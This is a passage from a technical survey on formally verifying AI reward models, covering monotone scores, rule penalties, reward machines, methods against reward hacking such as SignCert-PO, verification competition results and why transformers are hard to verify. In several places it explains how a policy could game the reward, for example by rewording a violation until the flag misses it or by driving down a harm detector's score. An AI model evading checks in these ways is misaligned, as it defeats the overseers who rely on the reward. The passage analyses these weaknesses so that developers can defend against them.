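If the slope of g in v never exceeds L, the slope of r in v never exceeds L − L = 0. In the running example, the slope in v never exceeds 1, so subtracting v from the score makes it monotone on the whole square. A developer who knew only the Lipschitz constant, √10, would have to subtract 3.16v, which penalises severity more than necessary.

Training g together with the linear term lets g cancel part of the penalty, but two restrictions remain. Since the slope of g can't go below −L either, the slope of r can't go below −2L, which rules out a sudden drop at some severity. The other restriction comes from measuring distance in a straight line, because the slopes of g must then satisfy

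(∂g/∂h)² + (∂g/∂v)² ≤ L²

r can be flat in severity at a point only if ∂g/∂v equals L there. That forces ∂g/∂h to be 0, so the score is also flat in helpfulness at that point. Limiting the slope in each feature separately removes this side effect.

### Other proofs that monotonicity simplifies

If a score is monotone in every feature, its highest and lowest values on a box are at two opposite corners. On the box with h at least 0.5 and v at most 0.5, the running example rises with h and falls with v. Two runs of the network therefore give its exact range there, from 0 at (0.5, 0.5) to 2 at (1, 0). Two runs are enough even in 4,000 dimensions. If the score is monotone in only some features, the verifier must still search over the others.

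Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, use this shortcut to prove that physical systems stay safe. They train a network as a barrier certificate, which assigns a number to every state. The number must be below a threshold for starting states and above it for unsafe ones, and no step of the system may take it from below the threshold to above. Such a certificate proves the system never reaches an unsafe state.

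Their theorem concerns systems that are monotone themselves, meaning that a larger state or input never leads to a smaller next state. In a traffic network, for example, more cars now must never lead to fewer cars later. The theorem also requires that increasing any part of an unsafe state leaves it unsafe. Under these conditions, the system is safe exactly when a monotone barrier certificate exists, so restricting the search to monotone networks loses no generality.

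The verifier divides the possible states into boxes. The top corner of each box leads to a next state at least as large as any reached from elsewhere in the box, so the monotone certificate assigns that next state the highest value. One simulator run can therefore cover infinitely many states. Under mild assumptions about the boxes, the number of runs grows only linearly with the number of state variables. Alavi and colleagues certified a network of oscillators with 13,659 variables and a traffic network with 1,000, in settings where earlier methods failed to converge or ran out of memory.

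Their method assumes the system is monotone, usually based on knowledge of its physics, and the safety proof depends on that assumption. Developers of reward models have no physical law to rely on, so they have to judge whether people's preferences are monotone in a feature.

### Text and learned detectors

Monotonicity requires an order on the inputs, and raw text has no natural one. The coordinates of an embedding are numbers and so can be ordered, but increasing a given coordinate has no agreed meaning, so a score isn't safer just because it is monotone in that coordinate.

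A developer could define an order through edits, for instance by ranking a response as more severe when someone adds a dangerous instruction to it. But if the response ends with "Never do any of the following:", the added instruction may make it a better warning. Such an order also leaves most pairs of responses uncompared.

In practice, the severity score would probably come from a learned detector, and the proof covers only the detector's output. Detector errors can reverse the ranking that monotonicity was meant to secure. Under the monotone score r = h(2 − v) with h = 0.8, a violation of severity 0.9 that the detector rates at 0.3 scores 1.36, while one of severity 0.6 that it rates correctly scores 1.12. Monotonicity also guarantees that lowering the detector's output, with everything else equal, never reduces a policy's reward, whether or not the response is less harmful.

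Even a perfect detector doesn't solve the problem if the head also receives the transformer's features. The theorem holds φ fixed, but two different responses will rarely have the same φ. Suppose one feature, φ₁, happens to equal the real severity, and the head computes

r = 2φ₁ − v

For any fixed φ₁, the score 2φ₁ − v falls as v rises, so a verifier will prove that the head is monotone in v. But with a perfect detector, φ₁ equals v on every real response, so the score is 2v − v = v and the most harmful response gets the highest reward.

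Removing φ from the head would prevent this, but the score could then reflect only the qualities someone has chosen to measure. A less drastic option is to limit how much φ can affect the score. If r = g(φ) − 2v and g lies between 0 and 1, a response whose v is more than 0.5 higher than another's scores lower, however much their other features differ.

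## Constraints and rankings between responses

A developer may not want helpfulness to make up for some violations at all. In that case, every response that breaks a rule should score below every response that keeps it:

r(x) < r(y) for every x that breaks the rule and every y that keeps it

In the running example, suppose the rule is that v must stay below 0.8. The network fails because it gives a score of 1.1 to the response at (1, 0.9), which breaks the rule, and only 0.8 to the response at (0.5, 0.1), which follows it.

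### Subtracting a penalty

The developer can enforce the ranking without retraining the network. Let the flag f(x) be 1 if x breaks the rule and 0 if it doesn't, and replace the score with

r′(x) = r(x) − c · f(x)

The network's scores all lie between 0 and 2, so any c above 2 is enough. If x breaks the rule and y keeps it, then

r′(x) = r(x) − c ≤ 2 − c < 0 ≤ r(y) = r′(y)

This proof uses only the limits on the score, so it also holds for a transformer with a clipped output. Tighter limits allow a smaller penalty. In the running example, violations never score above 1.2, so any c above 1.2 would be enough.

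Rules can also have priorities. With a penalty of 2.5 for a minor rule and 5 for a serious one, a response that breaks only the minor rule scores at least −2.5, and one that breaks the serious rule scores at most −3. But even the minor penalty puts an excellent answer with one small fault below an empty reply, so a developer should use this kind of ranking only for rules important enough to justify that result.

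The proof assumes that the flag is correct. If the flag misses the violation at (1, 0.9), the response keeps its score of 1.1 and still ranks above the one at (0.5, 0.1). If it wrongly flags the clean response at (1, 0), a penalty of 2.5 reduces that response's score to −0.5. Raising c doesn't help with missed violations, and it lowers the scores of wrongly flagged responses further. It also increases the score gained by evading the flag, since rewording the violation at (1, 0.9) until the flag misses it would raise its score from −1.4 to 1.1.

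The penalty can also cancel out in training. Suppose a policy writes only two responses to a prompt, at (1, 0.9) and (0.8, 1). Both lose 2.5 points, and so does their average. The update therefore still makes the violation at (1, 0.9) more likely, exactly as it would without the penalty. (Methods that limit the average of a separate cost score give a statistical constraint instead, which allows individual violations.)

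### Rewards written as finite automata

A reward machine can express rules about the order of events, such as "ask before deleting a file". It is a finite automaton, a device with a fixed number of states, and it specifies the next state and a reward for each state and incoming label. A separate labelling function produces the labels from what happens in the environment.

Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, give the example of a robot that must visit office E, then office F, and then return to its starting point A, for rewards of 1, 2 and 10. Four states are enough:

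```
waiting for E:   on E, pay 1 and move to "waiting for F"
waiting for F:   on F, pay 2 and move to "waiting for A"
waiting for A:   on A, pay 10 and move to "done"
any other label: pay 0 and stay
```

A second automaton can describe a rule by accepting some sequences of labels and rejecting the rest. In *Using Large Language Models to Automate and Expedite Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Meshkat Alsadat, Gaglione and colleagues call this automaton and the reward machine compatible if the reward machine gives a positive reward only at the end of sequences that the automaton accepts.

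Suppose the rule is that a robot that enters F before E must earn nothing afterwards. Its automaton needs three states: "neither visited", "E came first" and "F came first", and it rejects any sequence that ends in the last of these. To check compatibility, a program runs both automata on the same labels and keeps track of the pair of states they are in. There are at most 4 × 3 = 12 pairs, so the program can follow every label from every pair it reaches. It soon finds a violation:

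| Label | Reward machine | Rule automaton | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | waiting for E | neither visited | – |
| F | waiting for E | F came first | 0 |
| E | waiting for F | F came first | 1 |

The developer can fix the machine by adding a "failed" state that gives zero reward and that the robot enters if it visits F too early. The search then finds no violation. This proves the rule for label sequences of every length, because each sequence passes only through pairs that the program has already checked.

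Meshkat Alsadat and colleagues use an automaton written by a language model as advice for learning an unknown reward machine. If the environment rewards a sequence that the automaton rejects, the automaton is incompatible with the reward machine, and their algorithm requests a new one. After a set number of attempts, it continues without an automaton. The advice made learning 30% faster in two case studies. In a safety check, the developer would instead keep the rule and change the reward machine.

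Exact checking is possible because reward machines are limited. They can't count without limit, so no reward machine can check whether texts of arbitrary length close as many brackets as they open. They can give only finitely many different rewards, so the score can't vary smoothly with helpfulness. Keeping track of 20 independent yes-or-no facts can take 2^20 states, or about a million. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, notes that reward machines built from logical specifications can become extremely large, which hinders verification.

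Reward machines also depend on their labels. Krug and Neider point out that a reward machine can't even reward reaching a particular square unless the labelling function identifies that square. Their symbolic reward machines replace labels with formulas about the raw observation, such as v ≥ 0.8. The formulas use linear arithmetic, so a solver can check that each state has exactly one next state for every possible input. For text, though, v would still have to come from a learned detector.

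### Testing agreement with a person's reward

Automata can check a reward against a rule. *Value Alignment Verification* asks how to check it against everything a person wants. The paper assumes that the person's reward and the robot's are both linear in the same features:

person: R(s) = w · φ(s)   robot: R′(s) = w′ · φ(s)

The robot is aligned if every policy that is optimal under its reward is also optimal under the person's. Comparing the weights directly would be too strict, because many different rewards lead to the same behaviour. The paper instead builds a list of inequalities:

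1. Find an optimal policy for the person's reward.
2. In each state s, take each optimal action a and each worse action b.
3. Compute Φ(s, a), the total of each feature that follows from taking a and then following the optimal policy, with later steps counting for less. Do the same for b.
4. Check that w′ · (Φ(s, a) − Φ(s, b)) > 0.

If the robot passes every check, then under its own reward each of the person's optimal actions is worth more than every alternative. Changing an action cannot improve the person's policy, so that policy is optimal for the robot too. The alternatives are never optimal, so a robot that maximises its reward will avoid them. The inequalities must be strict because a reward of zero everywhere would pass a test with "≥", even though it makes every policy optimal, including harmful ones.

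For a reward model scoring a fixed list of responses to one prompt, the construction reduces to differences between features. In the running example, the features are the outputs of the two ReLUs:

```
(1, 0)       features (1, 0)
(0.8, 1)     features (0, 0.8)
(0.5, 0.1)   features (0.4, 0)
```

Suppose the person likes (1, 0) best. The differences from the other two responses are (1, −0.8) and (0.6, 0). With the head's weights of 2 and 1, both checks give 1.2, so the network passes.

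But this shows only that the network ranks the right response first. A policy with a KL penalty also produces lower-scoring responses, so their order matters too. A check that (0.5, 0.1) beats the violation at (0.8, 1) uses the difference (0.4, −0.8) and gives 2 · 0.4 − 1 · 0.8 = 0, so the responses tie and the network fails. It would pass only if the first weight were more than twice the second.

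By linearity, if w′ passes for the differences d₁ and d₂, it also passes for d₁ + 3d₂ and for any other sum of positive multiples of d₁ and d₂. A finite list of checks can therefore decide infinitely many comparisons, provided the person's preferences are linear in those features.

### Assumptions and experiments

A tester who can't see the robot's weights can calculate them by asking for the reward in one state per feature. Asking which of two courses of action the robot prefers can also work. No finite number of observed actions can prove exact alignment, because a robot that picks between a right and a wrong action at random still passes a 20-question test about once in a million attempts. The paper avoids this problem by assuming that the robot always maximises some reward.

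In one experiment, a robot crosses an island. The person's reward is 50 for reaching the goal, −1 for each ordinary square and −50 for water. Any robot that meets the assumptions can be verified with two questions, whether it prefers reaching the goal to wandering over more squares and whether it prefers ordinary squares to water. On random grids, tests based on the robot's weights or stated preferences classified every robot correctly, but tests based on its actions made some mistakes.

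In another experiment, which used a driving simulator, a program estimated the person's reward from answers about which of two drives was better, so the tester didn't need to be able to write the reward down. With simulated answers, the best tests were 100% accurate, and one of them needed only six of the program's 100 questions. In a small pilot with real people's answers, accuracy dropped to 72%.

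The paper calls the shared linear features its biggest assumption and argues that they could come from inside a neural network. A reward model has that structure, and its developer can read both w′ and φ. But the developer doesn't know w, and using human comparisons in place of w is ordinary testing.

### How far the weights can move

Satisfying an inequality narrowly is less reassuring than satisfying it by a wide margin. If the test is w · d > 0, the weights can move a distance of |w · d| / ‖d‖ before the sign changes. Ono and colleagues use this distance to judge how fragile a policy update is.

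Recall that the update favours responses that score above their group's average. Let A_j be the amount by which response j exceeds the average, φ_j its features, and φ̄ the group's average features. The certified sign-preservation radius is

Δ_j = |A_j| / ‖φ_j − φ̄‖

The proof is short. If the head's weights change from w to w + δ while the features stay fixed, then

A_j(w + δ) = A_j(w) + δ · (φ_j − φ̄)

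The last term can't be larger than ‖δ‖ · ‖φ_j − φ̄‖, so no δ shorter than Δ_j can change the sign of A_j. The radius Δ_j is exact because a δ of that length, pointing along or against φ_j − φ̄, brings A_j to zero.

For the three responses above, the average score is 1.2 and the average features are about (0.47, 0.27).

| Response | Score | A_j | Distance of features from average | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
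| (1, 0) | 2 | +0.8 | 0.60 | 1.34 |
| (0.8, 1) | 0.8 | −0.4 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| (0.5, 0.1) | 0.8 | −0.4 | 0.27 | 1.46 |

The last two responses have the same score, but the violation's features are much further from the average, so a smaller change in the weights can move its score across the average. Changing the weights from (2, 1) to about (1.63, 1.42) would give the violation the average score. The radius also depends on the other responses in the group. The same violation had a radius of 0.44 in the earlier group of four.

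An update can have a large radius and still go in the wrong direction. If the true reward is h − 2v, the three responses should get 1, −1.2 and 0.3. The average is 0.03, so the update should favour the response at (0.5, 0.1). With the network's rewards, the update discourages that response instead, and this mistake has the largest radius of the three.

Ono and colleagues' training method, SignCert-PO, multiplies each A_j by 1 − ε/Δ_j. They choose ε so that a set fraction of the responses in each batch have a radius Δ_j below it. For those responses the factor is negative, which reverses the update, and this helps only if fragile signs are usually wrong. With ε = 1, the three values of A_j in the example would become +0.20, +0.31 and −0.13, so the method would encourage the violation more strongly than the clean, helpful response.

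Their experiments suggest that the method often helps. They trained policies to summarise posts (TL;DR) and follow instructions (AlpacaFarm), then used a stronger model as a stand-in for the true reward to compare the policies' responses with reference responses. The table gives win rates in percent. "Best alternative" is the highest win rate among three other methods for reducing reward hacking.

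| Task and policy | Before training | Standard training | Best alternative | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 47.0 | 60.0 |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 78.3 | 66.0 |
| TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 69.1 | 72.0 |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 90.0 | 91.2 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 | 48.6 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

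SignCert-PO came first in five of six settings, though two of those leads are small enough to be noise. It gained most when the reward model was small or had little training data. It did not replace the KL penalty, since the true reward collapsed under both SignCert-PO and standard training when β was 0.001.

Ono and colleagues also prove that the head's radius is at least as large as a first-order estimate of the whole network's radius, so a smaller change that includes the transformer could flip the sign. When they randomly perturbed the whole reward model, responses with larger head radii tended to keep their signs (a rank correlation of 0.72), so the radius is still useful for comparing responses.

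### Lean proofs about utility

*Value Alignment Verification* assumes that a person's preferences can be written as a reward. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem gives conditions under which they can, and *From Axioms to Algorithms* proves the theorem in Lean.

The theorem concerns a finite, non-empty set of outcomes and all the lotteries over them, where a lottery gives each outcome a probability. It assumes that a person can compare any two lotteries and that the comparisons are transitive. It also assumes continuity (if p is better than q and q is better than r, some mixtures of p and r are better than q and others worse) and independence (mixing two lotteries with the same third one doesn't change which is better). Under these assumptions, each outcome can be assigned a utility so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

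The proof constructs these utilities by starting with 1 for the best outcome and 0 for the worst. If someone is indifferent between a holiday in Rome and a gamble with a 70% chance of Paris (the best) and a 30% chance of a remote village (the worst), Rome gets 0.7. A further theorem shows that the utilities are unique except for their zero point and unit.

The parts about AI are much weaker. The claim about learned reward models is an axiom, and it is false as printed in the paper. The code defines a reward model's preferences by expected utility, but only as a default that a user can override, so someone could define a model that prefers p to q and makes no other comparisons. That model would fit a dataset containing only that comparison, but its preferences would be incomplete. This contradicts the axiom, and Lean will accept a proof of any statement from a contradiction.

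Other parts are placeholders. The function that should turn preferences into utilities returns 0 for every outcome. The demonstration uses four technology stocks and a simulated investor who answers "yes" to every comparison. A comment in the code lists utilities of 0.85 for Apple and 0.72 for Microsoft, but the code as printed would return 0 for both.

The definition of an aligned AI has two faults that no proof checker would catch:

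- **Safety.** For every lottery with some chance of catastrophe, there must be a lottery that the AI likes at least as much. The AI likes every lottery at least as much as itself, so even an AI that ranks catastrophe first meets this condition.
- **Deference.** The text explains that if people prefer p to everything they prefer q to, the AI should prefer p to q. The printed formula has p and q the wrong way round in the condition. If people prefer Paris to Rome, it requires the AI to like Rome at least as much as Paris.

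Lean checks whether a proof follows from the definitions. Someone still has to read the definitions and decide whether they mean what they should.

### When annotators disagree

Preference data usually comes from many people, and a single score has to combine their views. Social choice theory, the study of voting rules, offers two requirements that a developer might want to verify:

- **Pareto optimality:** if everyone prefers a to b, then a scores higher.
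- **Pairwise majority consistency:** if the majority preferences contain no cycle, every response scores higher than any response that a majority likes less.

The exception for cycles is necessary. If three people rank responses from best to worst as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, then majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. No scores can agree with all three of these majority preferences.

Bradley-Terry training violates majority consistency even when the model can assign any score to each response. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) illustrates this with five people ranking three colours. Two rank them red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. A majority prefers blue to each of the other colours, but fitting Bradley-Terry to all the comparisons gives red the highest score, at 1.55, with blue at 1.24 and green at 0.

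The reason is that the fit ranks responses by their total number of wins, a voting rule called the Borda count. Red wins 7 comparisons, blue 6 and green 2. At the minimum of the loss, with every pair compared equally often, each response's predicted wins must equal its actual wins:

Σⱼ σ(rᵢ − rⱼ) = Σⱼ (share of people who prefer i to j)

The left side grows with rᵢ, so a response with more wins gets a higher score. This guarantees Pareto optimality, because a response that everyone prefers to another wins more comparisons in total.

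One exception is when people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula. The top-scoring response then also beats every other response by majority, as *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) mentions another, in which only one person labels each pair, so the data contains no split votes, though the people who weren't asked may still disagree.

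If the score must be linear in fixed features, even Pareto optimality can fail. Suppose annotators compare four responses, and 60% of them rank the responses by accuracy plus length, while the other 40% rank them by accuracy minus length.

| Response | Length (hundreds of words) | Accuracy | Bradley-Terry score, relative to W |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| X | 2 | 3 | 0.159 |
| Y | 6 | 4 | 0.492 |
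| Z | 6 | 4.01 | 0.489 |

Everyone prefers Z to Y because Z is slightly more accurate and equally long, but the fitted model ranks Y higher. Its weights are about 0.16 for length and −0.30 for accuracy. The annotators split 60–40 between X and W, which differ by 100 words, and also between Y and W, which differ by 500. A weight on length that fitted the first split would predict an 88% majority in the second. The negative weight on accuracy offsets this overestimate. A linear reward with a weight of 1 on each feature would have satisfied both requirements.

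This problem extends beyond Bradley-Terry. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives a theorem by Ge and colleagues showing that, for every loss in a broad class of convex losses, some set of preferences makes the best linear reward violate both requirements. The proof also uses two almost identical responses. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) describes later work showing that polynomials of limited degree don't solve the problem either.

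For a given linear head and list of responses, the requirements are easy to check. Each unanimous or majority preference for a over b gives one inequality, w · (φ_a − φ_b) > 0. Nasipuri and colleagues also repair the reward. They add an adjustment to each response's score, using linear programming to find the smallest total adjustment that satisfies every inequality by a margin η. If the majority preferences form cycles, they drop enough of those preferences to break the cycles but keep every unanimous one.

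A positive adjustment doesn't prove that no linear reward can satisfy the requirements. In the example above, with weights limited to at most 1, a margin of 0.1 requires a total adjustment of 0.09 because Y and Z differ by only 0.01 in accuracy. With a margin of 0.01, no adjustment is needed.

The repair also works only for responses on the list, since a new response has no adjustment. Only the linear part can score new text, and it may still violate the requirements. Nasipuri and colleagues developed a second program that also penalises the linear part for each comparison it gets wrong. On a dataset of real preferences with separate labels from each annotator, the resulting linear reward had 16% fewer violations than a linear Bradley-Terry model.

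## How large a network can be verified

The largest network in the 2026 verification competition has 138 million parameters, and the winning tool proved every property posed for that network. The same tool failed on more than a third of the problems about transformers with only about 70,000 parameters. Reward models are transformers, usually with billions of parameters, so the transformer result better indicates what their developers can expect.

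### The 2026 competition

Each problem in the competition consists of a network, a property and a time limit. Those who propose a set of problems choose its time limits, which are meant to total at most six hours. Each team picks one of three rented machines of equal cost, two with a graphics card and one with 64 processor cores. A correct proof or counterexample adds 10 points and a wrong verdict subtracts 150, so guessing raises a team's expected score only if the guess has more than a 15 in 16 chance of being right. Ladner and colleagues then rescale the points so that the best tool on each set gets 100.

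α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%, and scored 2,344 out of a possible 2,400. Vibecheck, written largely by the AI coding agent Claude Code, settled 3,108 and scored 2,279. PyRAT came third, well behind, with 1,814. α,β-CROWN had also won the year before, against six other tools instead of twelve, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The choice of machines stayed the same, but the main track grew from 16 sets of problems to 24, so the totals for the two years aren't comparable.

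The 94% depends heavily on the choice of problems. A set of problems enters the main track only if at least half the teams vote for it, and teams may prefer problems that their tools can handle. Nearly a third of the problems come from safeNLP's tiny sentence classifiers, and α,β-CROWN settled all of those. It settled 91% of the rest. Of the 209 problems it left open, 77 involve vision transformers, though such problems make up only 6% of the track.

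### Why parameter counts mislead

| Networks | Parameters | Input values that vary | Time limit | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 20 s | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 of 200 |
| CORA image classifiers | 575,000–1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 30 s | 152 of 180 |
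| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 160 of 200 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 10 min | 32 of 32 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 1 to 150,528 | about 20 min | 18 of 18 |

The lattice networks are the clearest example of how little the parameter count can matter. The largest has 67 million parameters, but many of them are zero, and only two inputs vary. A verifier can therefore divide the two-dimensional input square quite finely before there are too many pieces to check.

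Some of the 18 properties for the image classifier VGG-16 allow only one pixel to change, while others allow changes to all 150,528 input values. If a single value varies, the possible inputs form a line segment, and most of the network's ReLUs are likely to stay either on or off along it, so the verifier can handle the millions of weights attached to them with little more than multiplication. Each proof also covers only one image and its altered copies, so the 18 proofs cover a tiny fraction of the images VGG-16 might receive.

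The two vision transformers are tiny by comparison, with two and three layers and three attention heads per layer. They cut each 32 × 32 image into 4 or 16 patches, which serve as tokens, and classify about 60% of images correctly. They are shallow and narrow because transformers are hard to verify, and they replace layer normalisation, a standard part of the architecture, with a simpler operation. The property to prove is that the classification stays the same if every colour value changes by at most 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file.

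α,β-CROWN proved 123 of these 200 properties, Vibecheck 111 and PyRAT 70. The designers had removed images that simple linear bounds could already handle, so the success rate on randomly chosen images would be higher. The results also list 200 proofs out of 200 for ACT, a tool that came tenth overall. That figure is hard to interpret, because the designers had removed most images with counterexamples too, and they warn that the set may not reveal a tool that wrongly reports properties as proved.

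### What makes a transformer hard to verify

A ReLU network multiplies its inputs only by fixed weights. A transformer also multiplies values that both depend on the input. To decide how much token i should attend to token j, it computes an attention score

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

where the query qᵢ and the key kⱼ are lists of d numbers calculated from the two tokens. Bounds on a product can be poor even in simple cases. If q and k both equal some number t between −1 and 1, their product is t², which is never negative. A verifier that knows only the two ranges has to allow for −1.

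The softmax function then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

aⱼ = e^(sⱼ) / (e^(s₁) + … + e^(sₙ))

Every attention weight depends on every score, so changing one token affects all the weights. The transformer multiplies these weights by other values computed from the tokens, which introduces another set of products. Splitting into cases also helps less than it does for ReLUs, because a ReLU is exactly linear once it is fixed as on or off, while softmax and products remain curved however finely their input ranges are divided.

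Layer normalisation subtracts the average from a token's features and divides by their standard deviation. With two features, the result is always 1 for the larger and −1 for the smaller. Changing the features from (0.50, 0.51) to (0.51, 0.50) therefore flips the output from (−1, 1) to (1, −1). Real transformers have thousands of features and add a small constant before dividing, which makes the change less abrupt, but a verifier still has to rule out a standard deviation close to zero. The batch normalisation in the competition's transformers uses averages that stay fixed after training, so it is a linear operation.

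These errors compound with depth, as they do in Lipschitz bounds. If each layer made the range of possible values 10% too wide, the range after 32 layers would be about 21 times its true width.

### Exact bounds for softmax

*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) removes one of these sources of error. It finds the lowest value that a softmax-weighted sum can take when each attention score lies in a known interval. Suppose three tokens have values 0, 1 and 2, and each of their attention scores is between −1 and 1. A crude method bounds each weight separately. No weight can fall below 0.063, so the sum is at least 0.063 · 1 + 0.063 · 2 = 0.19. This bound is lower than it needs to be because it ignores that the weights add up to 1.

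The exact answer comes from looking at one score at a time. With the others fixed, the sum has the form

(c·y + A) / (y + D), where y = e^s

and its slope in y always has the same sign. The lowest value is therefore at one end of the interval, which leaves 2³ = 8 combinations for three tokens. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi prove that only four of them matter. Once the tokens are in order of their contributions, the cheapest ones take their highest scores and the rest take their lowest:

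```
none high:              (0 + 1 + 2) / 3                        = 1
token 1 high:           (0·2.72 + 1·0.37 + 2·0.37) / 3.45      = 0.32
tokens 1 and 2 high:    (0·2.72 + 1·2.72 + 2·0.37) / 5.80      = 0.60
all high:               (0 + 1 + 2) / 3                        = 1
```

The sum can't go below 0.32. For n tokens, the method checks n + 1 candidates instead of 2ⁿ, and no sound method that uses only the intervals can give a tighter bound.

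They tested it on image classifiers with a single attention block. The table gives the share of images for which each method proved that the classification can't change. Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

| Task | Tokens | Permitted change per pixel | Linear bounds | With exact softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 0 and 1 | 16 | 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% |
| Digits 0 and 1 | 49 | 0.03 | 46.5% | 92.5% |
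| All ten digits | 16 | 0.03 | 0.1% | 1.2% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST), with a feed-forward layer | 16 | 0.02 | 5.6% | 14.0% |

The digit figures count only images the network classified correctly, while the clothing figures count all images, of which the network got 71% right. The gains are large for the easiest task, but even the improved method proves little when the task involves ten digits.

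On synthetic blocks with four tokens, the new method certified 15 of 24 cases, taking about 0.03 seconds each. A branch-and-bound verifier, which searches exhaustively, certified 12 with ten minutes per case.

The bounds also worsen quickly as the input set grows. A proof needs a margin above 0. For the 16-token network that separates 0 from 1, raising the permitted change from 0.02 to 0.05 lowered the average proved margin from 1.9 to −74.5 with linear bounds, and from 4.6 to −2.1 with exact softmax.

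Most of the remaining gap comes from treating related quantities as independent. The attention scores and the values that the weights multiply all depend on the same input, and the input that is worst for one token may not be worst for another. In a tiny test with one row of attention, loose bounds on the values accounted for about three quarters of the remaining gap. None of the networks had several blocks or layer normalisation, so these experiments don't show how fast the error would grow in a full transformer.

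### Undecidability and the length of texts

Better tools can tighten bounds, but verification also has mathematical limits. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies whether any text makes a given transformer output a score of at least c. Such a text is a counterexample to the property "the score stays below c". Like a reward model, these transformers read a text and compute one number from the features of its last token.

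For one idealised class of transformers, it is provably undecidable whether a given transformer accepts any text at all, meaning that no program can answer correctly in every case. These transformers can read texts of any length, calculate with unlimited precision and give all their attention to the highest-scoring tokens. The proof builds transformers that accept a text only if it spells out a valid solution to a tiling puzzle. Solutions can be arbitrarily large, and no program can decide in general whether one exists. The question remains undecidable even if the precision may grow only slowly with the length of the text.

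A real reward model has a maximum text length and stores each number in a fixed number of bits. Either restriction makes verification decidable, but it remains hard. With a length limit n, the problem is NP-complete relative to n itself, like the verification of ReLU networks. With fixed-width numbers and no length limit, it is NEXPTIME-hard, so no fast general method can exist. NEXPTIME is a much larger class than NP, and solutions to its problems can be exponentially long.

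Like the NP-completeness proof for ReLU networks, these results concern the worst case and don't rule out incomplete methods. Switching to another architecture doesn't avoid the problem in general. *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (2025) proves that satisfiability is undecidable for state space models, which some developers use instead of transformers.

### Translating transformers into automata

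*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) proposes translating the transformer into a weighted automaton, which is easier to analyse. Like a reward machine, a weighted automaton has a finite number of states, but each transition carries a weight. It computes its output for a text by multiplying the weights along each path through the states and adding the products for all paths. Standard algorithms can compare such automata and check their properties.

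The translation starts by rewriting one attention layer as a machine that reads tokens one by one and updates running totals. As printed, the formulas divide by the total weight twice. For a text with one token of value v₁, they give v₁ / e^(q·k₁), where attention gives v₁. Dropping the last division fixes this. A deeper problem is that q is the query of the last token, so a machine reading from left to right can't compute q until it reaches that token.

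The next step is to run this machine on many texts and put the outputs in a table. The table has a row for each possible beginning and a column for each possible ending, and each cell holds the output for the combined text. A compressed version of the table gives the automaton's states and weights. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, and beginnings and endings of at most two tokens, the full table would have about 10^20 cells.

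The transformer in this work has one layer and no feed-forward or normalisation layers. A proof about the automaton would apply to the transformer only as far as the approximation holds, and the approximation comes from texts below a length limit.

### The size of reward models

The reward model that Fu and colleagues trained on Gemma2-2B has over 25,000 times as many parameters as the competition's vision transformers. Nvidia's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward has 70 billion parameters, nearly a million times as many as the vision transformers.

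The difference in shape probably matters more for a verifier. A reward model built on Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, so it computes about 500 million attention scores on a text of 1,000 tokens. The larger of the two vision transformers computes between 2,000 and 3,000 per image.

The network sizes in the competition are not an upper limit on what can be verified. Its problems have short time limits, and Ladner and colleagues cite ZonoGPT, a 2026 method aimed at large GPT models. But a tool that handled three layers perfectly would still be far from verifying a complete reward model, so developers who want a proof today have to settle for one that covers only part of the network.

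### Verifying only the head

The simplest approach is to leave out the transformer. The developer treats the features φ as free inputs, defines a region around them and proves a property of the head alone. For a linear head, this takes only the arithmetic that Kezins and colleagues used on guardrail classifiers. A head with a hidden layer would resemble the safeNLP networks, which current tools handle easily. However, 662 of the 1,080 safeNLP boxes contained a counterexample, even though the networks had been trained to resist them.

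In the running example, leaving out the first layer lets p and q take any values between 0 and 1. The best possible bound is then 3, the same as plain intervals gave, while the true maximum is 2.

A head-only proof covers every text whose features fall inside the region. Checking whether a particular text's features do requires running the transformer on it, and applying the head to those features would then give its score. The proof therefore adds little for texts already run through the transformer, and nobody knows whether it applies to any other text.

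This problem disappears if the region is certain to contain the features of every text. Many transformers end with a normalisation layer, which limits the length of φ. With 4,096 features, and with the layer's learned scaling factors absorbed into w, that length is at most √4096 = 64. For every text, then,

|r − b| ≤ 64 · ‖w‖

If ‖w‖ is 0.1, no text can score more than 6.4 above or below b. The bound holds for a model of any size and covers the transformer as well as the head. But it uses only the length of φ, so it gives the same limit for harmful and harmless responses.

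### Distilling the model into a small network

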